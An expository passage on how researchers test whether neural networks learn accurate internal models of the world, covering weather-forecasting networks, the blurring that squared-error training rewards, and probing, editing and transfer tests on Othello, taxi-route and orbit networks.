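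Tests of whether such networks behave like the atmosphere have had mixed results. In "Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model" (2024), Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam reported that Pangu-Weather, a network from Huawei, responded much as theory predicts to artificial situations such as a patch of steady heating in the tropics. But Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that the same network does not reproduce the butterfly effect. Very small disturbances in the real atmosphere grow quickly at first, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, but they grew far too slowly in the network. Larger disturbances grew at about the right rate.

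A training score can favor forecasts that are physically impossible. Suppose a storm with winds of 40 meters per second is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and the other will be calm. A forecast that picks one town has a squared error of zero when it is right and 40² + 40² = 3,200 when it is wrong, for an average of 1,600. A forecast of 20 meters per second in both towns always has an error of 20² + 20² = 800. The blurred forecast scores better, although the weather it describes will never happen. Squared error is lowest on average when a network predicts the average outcome, so this blurring doesn't show that the network has failed to learn its task. If the network instead gave probabilities for the whole weather pattern and was scored by a strictly proper rule, blurring would not improve its average score.

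Researchers have used extreme weather to test how networks perform outside their training data. In 2025, Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones (Categories 3 to 5) from the training data of the weather network FourCastNet, and found that it could no longer forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network had some success forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. The same year, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared several leading networks with the European Centre's physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model did better, and the networks' errors were larger when an event broke the record by more.

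### What each kind of test measures

These experiments measure four different things, and a good model can fail each test for reasons that have little to do with its fidelity:

| What the test measures | Example of a result | How a good model could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the state can be read from the network | 99% of Othello squares | The probe looks for the state in the wrong terms, such as black and white |
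| Whether the network uses that state | Edits cut errors from 2.68 to 0.12 | The edit reaches only one of the layers that use the state |
| Whether histories that reach the same state agree | 0.98 for random Othello games, 0.50 for random walks in Manhattan | Small differences in probability cross an arbitrary threshold |
| Whether the network applies the state to a new task | Poor predictions of gravitational force | The new task requires facts that the data don't determine |

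A network that passes one test may fail the next. In the taxi experiment, a probe correctly identified the intersection 91 percent of the time from a network that scored 0.10 for compression. Othello networks trained on random games do well on the first three tests, but Vafa and colleagues found that similar networks do badly on the fourth. When they fine-tuned networks on random labels for Othello boards, a transformer trained on the game scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for separating different ones, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84.

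The networks were especially likely to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. One possible reason is that the last layer keeps only the information used to predict the next token, as in the experiment with two random bits. Fine-tuning may then rely on whatever information is most accessible in that layer, even if earlier layers contain the whole board. A network that has the right state can therefore transfer poorly because it doesn't readily use that state for new tasks. Vafa and colleagues also give the share of legal predictions as about 90 percent in one place and nearly 100 percent in another, so these networks may have been weaker predictors than the original Othello-GPT.

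Other failures clearly came from the networks. The random-walk network produced impossible streets even though its data covered the real ones, and the orbit network did not capture how distance affects the force even though its data contained that effect. The shortest-route networks failed on detours mainly because their data included no wrong turns to recover from. Random walks include many wrong turns, and the network trained on them still completed 97 percent of its routes when half of its turns were subject to detours.
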